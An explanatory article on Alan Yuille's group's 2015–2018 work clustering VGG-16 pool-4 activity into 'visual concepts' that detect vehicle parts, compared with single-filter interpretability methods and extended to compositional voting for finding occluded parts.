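# Alan Yuille's Work on Visual Concepts in Convolutional Networks

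## What visual concepts are and how the 2015 method finds them

A visual concept is a recurring pattern of activity inside an image-recognition network, together with the patches of photographs that produce it. In 2015 Alan Yuille and his colleagues sorted the internal activity of a network trained only to name whole objects into a few hundred groups for each type of vehicle. Many of the groups corresponded to recognisable pieces of a vehicle, such as a tyre, a licence plate or the tip of an aeroplane's wing, although nobody had labelled those pieces for the network. The finding was evidence about how such networks, which most people treated as black boxes, store what they have learned. It also gave the researchers a set of parts for a different kind of vision system, which represents an object explicitly as parts in a spatial arrangement.

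Yuille earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Cambridge before turning to computer vision. At the time of the first paper, he was at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); he moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2016. His co-authors were Jianyu Wang and Vittal Premachandran, also at UCLA, and Zhishuai Zhang of the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Yitu Technology.

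*Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) mostly uses the terms "clusters" and "dictionary elements". *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a longer article, makes "visual concepts" the main term and adds several details of the procedure.

### Filters, layers and feature vectors

A convolutional neural network (CNN) turns an image into a decision through a sequence of layers, each containing a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that slides across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the values underneath and adds the products, and a negative total becomes zero. The result is the filter's response at that position. The responses over all positions form a map, with high values where the input resembles the weights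 and low values elsewhere. Filters in the first layer work directly on pixel colours, and filters in each later layer work on the maps from the layer before, so later filters can respond to more complicated patterns. Training sets the weights. The network predicts a label for a photograph, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Yuille's group used VGG-16, one of the networks that Simonyan and Zisserman built at Oxford and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has thirteen layers of 3×3 filters, followed by three layers that combine their responses into a score for each of 1,000 categories. It was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Among the filter layers are five pooling layers, each of which halves the width and height of every map by keeping only the largest response in each 2×2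 block. The number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512.

Most of the work on visual concepts uses pool-4, the fourth pooling layer. At this layer, a 224×224-pixel image is represented by a 14×14 grid of positions, each with 512 responses, one per filter. The responses at each position form a feature vector, which the 2015 paper calls a "population response". Each position depends on a window of 100×100 pixels, about a fifth of the image's area, so a feature vector is a numerical description of a patch roughly big enough to hold a car's wheel.

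### Building blocks for pattern theory

One motive for looking inside VGG-16 came from pattern theory, which the mathematicians Ulf Grenander and David Mumford developed. A pattern-theoretic model builds an image from elementary blocks that combine into progressively larger structures. Different objects can share blocks, much as sentences share words, so in principle a modest number of blocks can represent an enormous variety of images.

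In practice nobody had a good inventory. Wang and colleagues, writing in 2017 in Mumford's honour, noted that a grammar of English starts from words, which are given, while a photograph has no equivalent units given in advance. Yuille and others had earlier learned object models from edges alone, which leave out most of what a surface looks like. Other researchers had tried small patches of raw pixels, but these are sensitive to slight warping of the image. CNN features looked more promising because a network that recognises cars in thousands of different photographs needs features that tolerate some change in appearance. Yuille's group also hoped that a model with explicit parts would cope better than a CNN with partly hidden objects.

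### One unit or many

The 2015 paper concentrates on a narrower question. If VGG-16's activity contains the information that there is a wheel in the picture, does a single filter carry that information, or does a pattern of activity across many filters?

Neuroscientists had argued over the same question for decades. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), proposed that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The 2015 paper presents Barlow as a champion of this extreme, but the fewest neurons possible may be more than one, and the 2017 article gives more weight to the milder idea of a sparse code. The standard counterexample comes from motor control. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*,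 studied neurons in the arm area of the primate motor cortex, each of which is only broadly tuned to a direction of movement. They treated each neuron as an arrow along its preferred direction, weighted the arrow by how much the neuron's activity changed, and added the arrows up. The sum pointed in the direction the arm moved, which no single neuron could have specified with any precision.

Some research on CNNs supported the idea that single units represent recognizable concepts. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, then asked crowd workers to interpret each unit (a single filter). For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 image regions with the strongest responses, wrote down a common theme and marked the regions that did not fit it. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a theme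 that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. In the last pooling layer, many of the themes were objects, although the training labels had named only scenes. In that layer, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. A comparison network trained with object labels had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. But 115 of the scene network's 256 units in the last pooling layer did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the network might also use some other kind of code.

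A few months earlier, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik had pointed out a weakness in judging a unit by its strongest responses. A filter whose ten strongest responses are all to cats may still not respond to most other cats. (Zhou and colleagues also tested units against fully annotated scenes, where many performed well.) Agrawal and colleagues therefore scored each of 256 filters in a late layer as a separate detector, penalising both misses and false alarms. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that did well. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on increasingly large sets of filters. Most classes needed 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of the performance of all 256, but the person class needed 15, and cows and sofas needed 100.

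Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, under the usual methods of inspection, random mixtures of units in the high layers looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If that is right, finding a theme for one unit is weak evidence that the unit is special.

Wang and colleagues leaned towards the population view in 2015. Many filters act on the same image patch and many of their responses are non-zero, so studying one filter at a time ignores most of the activity. Agrawal and colleagues had used labelled examples to study whole objects, after reducing each filter's map to a single number. Their results left open whether object parts could be found in the joint activity at each position without labels.

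### The clustering procedure

The photographs came from PASCAL3D+, a collection in which annotators have marked the bounding boxes and certain landmark points of rigid objects. Wang and colleagues used six classes: cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. They handled each class separately, learning from half of its images and testing on the other half.

Wang and colleagues cropped each training image to the object's box and rescaled it so that the shorter side measured 224 pixels. They then ran it through VGG-16, without changing the network's weights, and randomly sampled its pool-4 feature vectors, 100 per image in the 2017 account. They divided each vector by its length, so that the vectors differed only in direction. Without this step, the mean detection score on car landmarks fell from 0.48 to 0.35 (out of 1), so they hypothesized that the visual information lies in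 the vector's direction and not in its magnitude.

The method then pools all the vectors for a class and clusters them. Each vector has 512 numbers describing a patch but doesn't include the patch's position in the image, so a front wheel at the lower left and a rear wheel at the lower right can end up in the same cluster.

The algorithm is K-means, a standard way to divide points into $K$ groups. Write $\mathbf{f}_p$ for a feature vector and $\mathbf{f}_v$ for the centre of cluster $v$. Let $V_{p,v}$ be 1 if vector $p$ belongs to cluster $v$ and 0 otherwise, with each vector in exactly one cluster. K-means tries to make the following cost small:

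$$F = \sum_{p,v} V_{p,v}\,\|\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{f}_v\|^2$$

K-means alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, so the process settles, though not always on the best possible clustering. Wang and colleagues used a variant, K-means++, which chooses starting centres that are well spread over the data, making a poor result less likely.

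An invented example with only two filters shows the mechanics. Take four patches with raw responses a = (4, 3), b = (24, 7), c = (0, 2) and d = (1.4, 4.8), and ask for two clusters. On the raw numbers b is so far from the rest that it gets a cluster to itself, and the other three share the second. Scaled to unit length, the vectors become:

- a = (0.8, 0.6)
- b = (0.96, 0.28)
- c = (0, 1)
- d = (0.28, 0.96)

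With b and c as the starting centres, a joins b, because its squared distance is 0.128 to b and 0.8 to c. Likewise, d joins c. The new centres are the averages of the two groups, (0.88, 0.44) and (0.14, 0.98). Another round of assignment changes nothing, and the final sum of squared distances from the patches to their centres is 0.104. Patches a and b are now together because the first filter responds most strongly in both, even though b's responses were several times stronger than a's.

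K-means requires the analyst to choose $K$. In 2015 Wang and colleagues began with as many clusters as the layer has filters, 512 at pool-4, and then merged those that overlapped. They ranked the clusters using the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when a cluster is compact and far from its neighbours. A cluster's spread is the average distance of its members from their centre. To score a cluster, one pairs it with each of the others, adds the two spreads and divides by the distance between the two centres; the largest of these ratios is the cluster's index. The ranking also favours larger clusters, because a cluster with only one member is compact but useless. The merging is greedy. It starts with the top-ranked cluster and finds the radius around its centre that encloses 95% of its members. Any lower-ranked cluster with more than half of its members inside that radius is merged into it,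 and the process repeats with the next remaining cluster.

Each centre that remains after merging, together with the image patches whose vectors belong to it, is one visual concept. Merging made the dictionary much smaller but, in most cases, made detection slightly worse. According to the 2017 article, each class typically needed roughly 200 visual concepts.

K-means divides any set of points into $K$ clusters, even when the points don't form separate groups, so the evidence for visual concepts has to come from what the clusters contain, not from their existence. On first inspection, the contents were promising because patches in the same cluster looked more alike than patches that strongly activated the same single filter.

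### When a visual concept fires

To use a visual concept as a detector, one takes a new image, computes its pool-4 vectors and scales them to unit length. The concept $v$ fires at position $p$ if

$$\|\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{f}_v\| < T$$

for some threshold $T$. Firing is looser than cluster membership, because a vector can be near several centres or near none. In the two-filter example, a new patch with unit vector (0.6, 0.8) lies 0.456 from one centre and 0.494 from the other. With a threshold of 0.7 both concepts fire, and with 0.4 neither does.

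A distance between unit vectors is really an angle in disguise. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{f}_v\|^2 = \|\mathbf{f}_p\|^2 + \|\mathbf{f}_v\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{f}_p\cdot\mathbf{f}_v = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A distance of 0.7 therefore means $0.49 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$, a cosine of 0.755, or about 41 degrees. That is a generous margin. Responses at pool-4 are never negative, so no two vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart, and the largest possible distance is about 1.41. Wang and colleagues picked out 0.7 in 2017 because at around that value most positions on an object activate one visual concept on average. At lower thresholds most positions activate none, and at higher ones three or more.

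The conversion from distance to cosine is exact only if the centre also has length 1. A K-means centre is an average of unit vectors, so it is slightly shorter. The two centres in the example have lengths of about 0.98 and 0.99. For a centre of length 0.9, a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine of 0.733. A later version of the method replaces K-means with a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which puts the centres on the unit sphere too.

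The cosine form also narrows the disagreement over whether one unit or many encode a visual concept. With unit vectors, testing whether a concept fires means multiplying 512 responses by 512 fixed weights, adding the products and comparing the total with a threshold, much as a filter does. A single unit in one additional layer could therefore detect a pattern spread over hundreds of VGG-16's filters. In 2017 Wang and colleagues proposed such units and called their approach consistent with both sides of the neuroscience debate.

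### Limits built into the method

Each class has its own dictionary of clusters, learned only from images of that class, so the method cannot discover, for example, that cars and buses both have wheels as a shared part. Much of pattern theory's appeal is that objects can share parts, so this is a real gap in the method.

The method also relies on hand-drawn bounding boxes around the objects. Cropping and rescaling make the same part roughly the same size in every image, which matters because a pool-4 window always covers 100×100 pixels. If a car appeared at half the usual size, the window that normally holds a wheel would also include part of the door and bumper, and the feature vector would change. The method does not correct for viewpoint, so wheels seen from the front and wheels seen from the side ended up in separate clusters.

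Finally, all six classes are rigid vehicles. A car door keeps its shape and its position relative to the wheels, unlike a cat's leg, which bends and can be almost anywhere around the cat. PASCAL3D+ contains only rigid objects, so the 2015 experiments could not test whether clusters of feature vectors pick out the parts of animals or people as well.

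## How well visual concepts match object parts

In both papers, Wang and colleagues tested visual concepts as part detectors, for example by using a cluster that seemed to represent wheels to detect wheels and counting its mistakes. They applied every visual concept to photographs excluded from the clustering and compared the detections with locations that human annotators had marked. They then looked for a single filter that could do as well.

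### The test

The first set of annotations came with PASCAL3D+, which marks landmarks called keypoints. Each type of vehicle has roughly ten, including wheels, headlights and the corners of windscreens. PASCAL3D+ labels the left and right front wheels separately, but nobody could tell them apart in a 100×100-pixel patch, so Wang and colleagues merged such labels and dropped the rare ones. This left seven keypoints for cars and four to six for each other class.

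In the 2017 article, a concept counts as detecting a keypoint if it fires within 56 pixels of it. This is a generous margin for an image whose shorter side is 224 pixels. When overlapping patches all trigger the concept, only the best match counts. The photographs are cropped to the vehicle, so most false alarms come from other parts of the same vehicle. This makes the test harder, because a car's side window looks much more like its rear window than like a tree.

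A detector's quality also depends on its threshold. A strict threshold gives high precision (the share of firings that are correct) but low recall (the share of true parts the detector finds), and a loose one tends to do the opposite. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds as one number between 0 and 1. To compute it, one ranks the firings from best match to worst, records the precision each time another true part is found, and averages these values over all the true parts, with a zero for any the detector misses.

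Suppose some photographs contain four headlights, and a detector fires five times, in order right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Its precision is 1 at the first headlight it finds, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It misses the fourth, which counts as 0, so its AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.60. mAP is the mean AP over all the parts of a class.

The clusters have no labels, so Wang and colleagues scored every cluster on every keypoint and reported the best cluster for each keypoint. They did the same with the 512 single filters, using the strength of the response as the score. The third method was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples. They trained it on the same pool-4 feature vectors, with labels marking which vectors were centred on which keypoint.

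The table gives the mAP for each class. The keypoint scores come from the 2015 paper. The part scores come from the 2017 article, which uses a denser set of annotations.

| Class | Keypoints: best filter | Keypoints: merged clusters | Keypoints: unmerged clusters | Keypoints: SVM | Parts: best filter | Parts: merged clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
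| Bicycle | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Train | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Aeroplane | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

On keypoints, the unmerged clusters beat the filters in five classes and tied on aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues attributed the tie to the wide range of angles in aeroplane photographs. When they repeated the test in 2017, the merged clusters beat the filters on aeroplanes, by 0.30 to 0.26. The SVM usually scored highest, as expected of a method trained on labelled examples, although the clusters beat it on motorbikes.

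Scores vary a great deal between parts of the same object class. For car wheels, the best cluster scored 0.94, the best filter 0.86 and the SVM 0.97. For headlights, the scores were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.76, so pool-4 contains a lot of information about headlights that no single cluster captures.

### Denser annotations

Ten keypoints are too few to test 200 clusters. Some clusters scored low in 2015 even though their patches looked very similar, because the patches showed horizontal edges or textures in places without a keypoint. The group therefore annotated the vehicles more thoroughly. A revision of the 2015 paper introduced the ImageNetPart annotations, and the 2017 article used the VehicleSemanticParts dataset. This dataset defines 133 semantic parts across the six classes, from 10 for buses to 39 for cars, and together they cover almost every pixel of each vehicle. The published comparison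 with single filters includes 100 of these parts.

Here the merged clusters outperformed the filters in all six classes. The filters did better on only a few individual parts, including three of the 17 aeroplane parts and two of the nine bus parts.

The car average of 0.53 is a little misleading, because the best cluster for each part scored 0.92 or more on nine of the 35 parts but averaged only 0.39 on the other 26. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that every semantic part has a visual concept that detects it "reasonably well" is hard to reconcile with the aeroplane results, where the best concept scored 0.15 or less on five of the 17 parts.

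The annotations also suit the method fairly well, because each semantic part is a region of 100×100 pixels, the same size as the window that a pool-4 vector describes. Some are familiar parts, such as a wheel or a licence plate. Others are closer to descriptions of a patch, such as "front bumper and ground" or an engine hood with an oblique line from top left to bottom right. A high score on a part of this second kind is good evidence that the cluster matches a consistent piece of the image, but weaker evidence that the network divides up cars as people do.

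Scores also fell when a later experiment in the 2017 article counted a detection only if its box sufficiently overlapped the annotated box. The best single concepts had averaged 0.55 over the six classes under the 56-pixel rule. Under the stricter rule they averaged 0.31 when the vehicle's size was known and 0.16 when it wasn't, compared with 0.40 and 0.26 for an SVM. Some of the drop probably comes from errors in position rather than recognition. For example, a concept that responds to the top of a wheel gives a detection slightly above the wheel's centre, which is close enough to count under the 56-pixel rule.

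### What the patches look like

Wang and colleagues also judged the clusters by eye, calling a cluster "tight" if its patches looked very similar. In one version of the 2015 paper, they estimated that about 80% of the car clusters were tight, compared with 20% of the filters. Another version gives 70% and 30%. These estimates are rough, as the difference between versions shows, but in both versions a much larger share of clusters than filters was tight.

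As a less subjective check, Yuille and his colleagues averaged the 500 patches closest to a cluster's centre, and separately the 500 patches that most strongly activated a filter. In the published examples, the cluster averages are visibly sharper. But a cluster can contain anywhere from 400 to 4,000 patches, so the average for the largest clusters shows only the eighth of patches closest to the centre. Agrawal and colleagues had also criticised the practice of judging detectors by their strongest responses. The AP scores are better evidence because they reflect every miss and false alarm.

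In a typical cluster, between 6 and 10 of the 512 filters respond strongly. That is more than the single filter a grandmother cell would imply, but the "population" in the paper's title is still fairly small.

### What the scores depend on

The 2015 paper tested several variations of the method, all on cars. The keypoint mAP was 0.48 with 512 clusters, 0.45 with 256, 0.43 with 128 and 0.40 with 64. Even 64 clusters did better than the best of 512 filters, which scored 0.38.

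The choice of layer mattered more. Clusters from pool-3, where each vector describes a smaller patch, scored only 0.29. Pool-5 clusters matched pool-4 clusters overall, at 0.47, but were better at big parts and worse at small ones. The windscreen score rose from 0.51 to 0.61, for instance, while the wheel score fell from 0.94 to 0.83. This fits the idea that different layers represent parts of different sizes.

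Viewpoint made the largest difference. Wang and colleagues divided the test photographs into five groups, from front to rear, and reported each keypoint's score from its best viewpoint. The mAP of the unmerged clusters rose from 0.48 to 0.67. Taking the best of five scores raises any method's result, and the filters and the SVM gained about as much, reaching 0.58 and 0.78. Still, the increase is large enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the network's internal representation depends on viewpoint.

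The normalisation result fits the population view less well. Without unit-length scaling, the clusters score 0.35, slightly worse than the single filters, which used raw responses. Scaling divides each response by a length that depends on all 512 responses, so it brings in information from the whole population. A single filter's scaled response would measure its strength relative to the other filters, and might be a better detector than the raw response. Some of the clusters' lead may therefore come from scaling rather than clustering.

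### One concept, several parts

Choosing the best visual concept for each part leaves most concepts unexamined. For cars, with 39 parts and about 200 visual concepts, this method covers at most a fifth of the concepts. So in 2017 Wang and colleagues looked for the part that each concept detected best.

Many concepts scored poorly when matched to a single part. A concept that fires on side windows also tends to fire on front windows, so its correct detections of one count as false alarms when it is scored on the other. When the researchers matched each concept to a group of two, three or four parts, and penalised it for missing any of them, the scores rose considerably. Most concepts did best with one, two or three parts, and the parts in a group often looked alike.

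The procedure itself causes part of the rise. The 39 parts can form about 92,000 groups of two to four, so a good fit is easier to find by chance. A larger group also contains more true instances, which raises the AP of even a random detector. But the groups in the published examples make sense. One concept covers side and front windows, and another covers the strip where the car meets the ground, whether that strip is the side of the body or the front bumper.

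Many of the concepts that still scored badly responded to background. The aeroplane dictionary has a concept for sky, and the train dictionary has one for railway track and another for trees. K-means groups whatever recurs inside the bounding boxes, and a box around an aeroplane contains a lot of sky. A few other concepts had no obvious meaning, which the researchers blamed on the limits of the clustering and of the network's features.

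A single part also usually activates several concepts, which tend to cover different pieces of it, such as the upper and lower halves of a wheel. Wang and colleagues reported that combining these concepts raised the AP by 0.25 on average, much more than switching from filters to clusters did.

### Is the comparison fair?

The clusters had a clear advantage because each dictionary covers a single class, whereas VGG-16's filters had to work for all 1,000 categories. Every entry in a dictionary learned from cropped cars can represent a detail of cars, while a filter that helps recognize cars may also have to help recognize dogs and teapots. The filters also had an advantage, since the best of 512 candidates is more likely to match a part by chance than the best of the 166 car clusters that remained after merging. Chance evidently didn't decide the result, because the clusters did better with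 only 64 candidates.

The comparison therefore supports the fairly modest claim that joint activity at pool-4 contains information about vehicle parts that is easy to extract without part labels and is mostly absent from single filters. It does not show that VGG-16 uses this information to recognise a car, since information present at pool-4 may have no effect on later layers. Neither paper reports an experiment that removes or alters a visual concept and measures the effect on the network's output.

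Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran such an experiment on single filters in a version of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, adapted to object detection. They switched off the filters in its last filter layer one at a time and found that only about 9 of the 256 mattered much for any given class. Switching off those nine together lowered the average class score by 48.6 points out of 69.2, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8. Human annotators judged that 40% of the influential filters responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. So this network relies on parts at least to some extent, and it does so through surprisingly few filters.

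The same researchers also tested filters as detectors of 105 object parts, including parts of animals and people. Yuille helped create the dataset, but their paper doesn't cite the work on visual concepts. The best single filter averaged an AP of 0.19, and the best combination of filters 0.24. Only 34 parts passed 0.30, the researchers' threshold for saying that the network had learned a part. Scores were high for large or distinctive parts (0.72 for a horse's torso) and low for small ones (0.07 for its ear). The combinations pooled the detections of several filters, so a false alarm from any one filter counted against the whole group, whereas a visual concept responds only when the overall pattern of activity is right. The low scores are therefore a reason not to assume that the results on vehicles would carry over to animals, but they don't show how well clusters would do on animals.

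### Later research on filters and concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) provided the strongest evidence for single filters as concept detectors in *Network Dissection*. They compared each filter's strongest responses with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. A filter counted as a detector if the overlap between the area where it responded and the labelled area exceeded a low threshold of 4% of their combined area.

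Bau and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, replacing its 256 filters with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it gives exactly the same answers as before. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original filters, but they matched 80% fewer. This contradicts the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures look just as meaningful as single units.

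Bau and colleagues' finding that single filters are more meaningful than random mixtures of filters is compatible with the results on visual concepts. A cluster centre is also a mixture of filters, but K-means places it where the network's activity is concentrated rather than at random, so it can still be more meaningful than a single filter. Bau and colleagues also noted that a concept often matches a combination of several filters. Their paper cites two datasets that Yuille co-authored but not the work on visual concepts.

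Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested well-chosen mixtures of filters directly on the same labelled images. For each concept they learned one weight per filter and used the weighted sum to mark where the concept appeared in an image. On average the weighted sums beat the best single filter in every category of concept, and for some colours they did up to four times as well. When the researchers limited the number of filters, performance peaked at 8 filters for object parts and 16 for whole objects. The 8 for parts is close to the 6 to 10 strongly responding filters in a typical visual concept, but the networks and methods differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

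*Net2Vec* gives the clearest support for the population view, but Fong and Vedaldi learned their weights from labelled examples, so their method is closer to the SVM than to the clusters. Their survey of earlier work describes a study in which clusters of activity from all the units in a layer detected parts better than individual filters did, which fits the work of Yuille's group. They presented their own contribution as measuring how a network encodes a concept, beyond showing that several filters do better than one.

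Both methods became standard baselines. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares against them and classes both as "global" because each assigns one fixed filter or one fixed set of weights to a concept. Visual concepts were not global in this sense, since a car wheel could have several clusters for its different views and pieces.

The closest parallel to the 2015 method is Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied to 100 ImageNet classes in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE also handles one class at a time and uses K-means to group pieces of images by a trained network's internal activity. However, it divides each photograph into segments at three levels of detail instead of using the fixed windows of a layer, then enlarges each segment to full size and runs it through the network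 separately. It also discards segments that fit their cluster poorly.

ACE estimates how much each cluster matters, which the work on visual concepts does not do. It nudges the network's internal activity towards a concept and records how often the score for the class goes up. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the resulting ranking by deleting segments from photographs. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

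Some of ACE's rankings were unexpected. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo were important, but the asphalt under the van was not, even though it appears in almost every photograph of one and forms a coherent cluster. Among the visual concepts, sky and railway track could likewise recur often enough to form clusters without the network relying on them. Checking this would require an importance test on the visual concepts themselves, because ACE's results concern a different network, a later layer and differently shaped pieces of image.

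*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) brings these two jobs, finding concepts and measuring their importance, into one framework. The first job can be seen as dictionary learning, the search for a set of basic vectors from which one can rebuild all the others. In the notation of the clustering procedure, the aim is

$$\mathbf{f}_p \approx \sum_v V_{p,v}\,\mathbf{f}_v$$

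K-means is the most restrictive case, because it assigns each patch to only one cluster. If a patch shows the edge of a wheel and the bottom of a door, K-means must assign it to one or the other, or create a third cluster for the combination. Clusters such as "front bumper and ground" may partly result from this restriction. Looser methods can represent a patch with a few dictionary entries in different amounts, so the same patch can count as part wheel and part door. Sparse autoencoders, now common in interpretability research, learn dictionaries of this looser kind.

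## Detecting hidden parts by voting, 2017 and 2018

The 2017 article on visual concepts begins with a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. Wang and colleagues pasted a guitar over part of the animal, and a deep network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. When they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle instead, the network again labelled the monkey a person, and it labelled the bicycle's handlebar a bird. They reasoned that the network had probably seen people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar, so it had overfitted to each object's usual surroundings. The article gives no failure rate, so the pictures serve only as illustrations. They introduce experiments on vehicles in which the researchers combined many visual concepts to find parts hidden by other objects.

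### Too many ways to hide an object

Wang and colleagues argued that occlusion (one object hiding part of another) produces too many cases to cover by adding examples to the training set, the usual remedy for an unfamiliar kind of image. For an object with $P$ parts and $N$ possible occluders, both the preprint and the published article give the number of occlusion patterns as on the order of $P^N$, which looks like a slip. If each part is either visible or hidden by one of the $N$ occluders, there are $N+1$ possibilities per part and $(N+1)^P$ patterns in total. With ten parts and five occluders, that is about 60 million patterns, compared with 100,000 from the printed formula. The corrected count strengthens the argument, and it still ignores the size, position and appearance of the occluders.

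In a shorter conference paper, *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2017) concluded that because any training set contains a biased sample of occlusion patterns, a model should learn only from unoccluded images and be robust to occlusion by design. In the essay *Deep Nets* (2018), Yuille similarly argued that the "combinatorial explosion" of real-world images calls for other approaches alongside deep networks.

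Although there are too many occlusion patterns to collect, a network may not need to train on all of them. It can recognise cars it has never seen, and it might similarly learn from some occlusions how to handle others. Occluded training images are also easy to make. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, describe several methods, including Cutout, which covers areas of a training photograph with grey boxes, and CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another photograph. The conference paper promised results from training on occluded images, but neither it nor its 2018 successor contains any. The experiments therefore show how well different methods handle occlusion that was absent from their training, but not whether training on occluded images would work just as well.

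### The test images

The test set, VehicleOcclusion, consists of the part-annotated vehicle photographs with two, three or four cut-out objects, none of them vehicles, pasted onto each vehicle at random. Two objects hide between 20% and 40% of the vehicle's pixels, three hide between 40% and 60%, and four hide between 60% and 80%. Because the objects are pasted on, the researchers know exactly where each part is even when it is completely hidden.

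The task is to find hidden parts as well as visible ones. If a bird covers a car's licence plate, the detector still has to draw a box where the plate is. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the annotated box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

The main competing method was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes that might contain an object and then classifies the contents of each. Wang and colleagues trained one model per vehicle class, treating each semantic part as a separate kind of object. They expected occlusion to cause errors at both stages. If a table hides a wheel, the model may not propose a box around the wheel, and even a perfect box would mostly contain table.

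### How compositional voting works

In compositional voting, each detected visual concept adds evidence for parts at particular distances and directions from it. A headlight, for example, suggests a wheel nearby. The method learns these relations separately for each pair of concept and part.

The algorithm first learns where a part, such as a wheel, lies relative to a visual concept. For each annotated wheel, it searches the pool-4 positions within 120 pixels for the feature vector closest to the concept's centre, and records the offset from that position to the wheel. Neighbouring pool-4 positions are 16 pixels apart, so the possible offsets form a 15×15 grid. After going through all the wheels, the algorithm keeps the offsets that occurred more often than average. If the concept represents the top of a wheel, these offsets point slightly downwards. For a concept unrelated to wheels, they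 are scattered over the grid.

Next comes the strength of the match. Let $r$ be the distance between a feature vector and the concept's centre. The algorithm builds one histogram of the smallest $r$ found around true wheels, $F^+(r)$, and another for places far from any wheel, $F^-(r)$. The evidence provided by a match at distance $r$ is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(r) = \log\frac{F^+(r)+\varepsilon}{F^-(r)+\varepsilon}$$

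where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is positive if a match this close is more common near wheels than elsewhere, and negative if it is less common.

Most concepts are of little use for detecting any given part. For each pair of concept and part, the algorithm sets a firing threshold on $r$ that misses only 5% of the true parts. It then ranks the concepts by how often they fire where the part is absent, and the 45 of about 200 that do so least often become the part's supporters. Wang and colleagues chose a large number so that enough supporters would remain visible when an occluder hid the others.

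In a new image, a supporter that fires at one position votes for the part at each of its learned offsets $\Delta p$:

$$\text{Vote} = (1-\beta)\,\Lambda(r) + \beta\log\frac{\text{Fr}(\Delta p)}{U}$$

Here $\text{Fr}(\Delta p)$ is how often that offset occurred in training and $U$ is the average frequency. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.7, which gives position more weight than the quality of the match. If a concept votes more than once for the same place, only its highest vote counts. The algorithm then replaces negative votes with zero and adds up the votes of all 45 supporters.

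Suppose a match is 10 times as common near wheels as elsewhere and occurs at an offset twice as frequent as average. With natural logarithms, the vote is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.69, or about 1.18. If the match were a tenth as common near wheels as elsewhere, the vote at the same offset would be about −0.21, and the algorithm would set it to 0.

A worse match shows more clearly why this last step matters. Suppose two supporters each vote 1.18 for a wheel, while a third lands on a pasted table, where the ratio is 1 to 10,000. The third vote would be −2.28, canceling almost all the evidence from the other two. The firing threshold excludes many such matches before they can vote, and setting negative votes to zero keeps the rest from lowering the total. Wang and colleagues summed up the principle with the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

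If the supporters gave independent evidence, the standard statistical method would be to add all the log-likelihood ratios, including the negative ones. Compositional voting discards the negative ones because they could mean that a supporter is either missing or merely hidden. The drawback is that it also ignores cases where a headlight is clearly missing because the place where it should be is in plain view.

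Size is another difficulty, because the learned offsets are in pixels and hold only for vehicles of a standard size. The method runs on each test image at ten sizes, finds the size at which each part scores highest, and runs again at the average of those sizes. On unoccluded vehicles this gives an mAP of 53.1 (out of 100), compared with 59.8 when the researchers supply the correct size. The drop is largest for trains, from 51.4 to 35.5.

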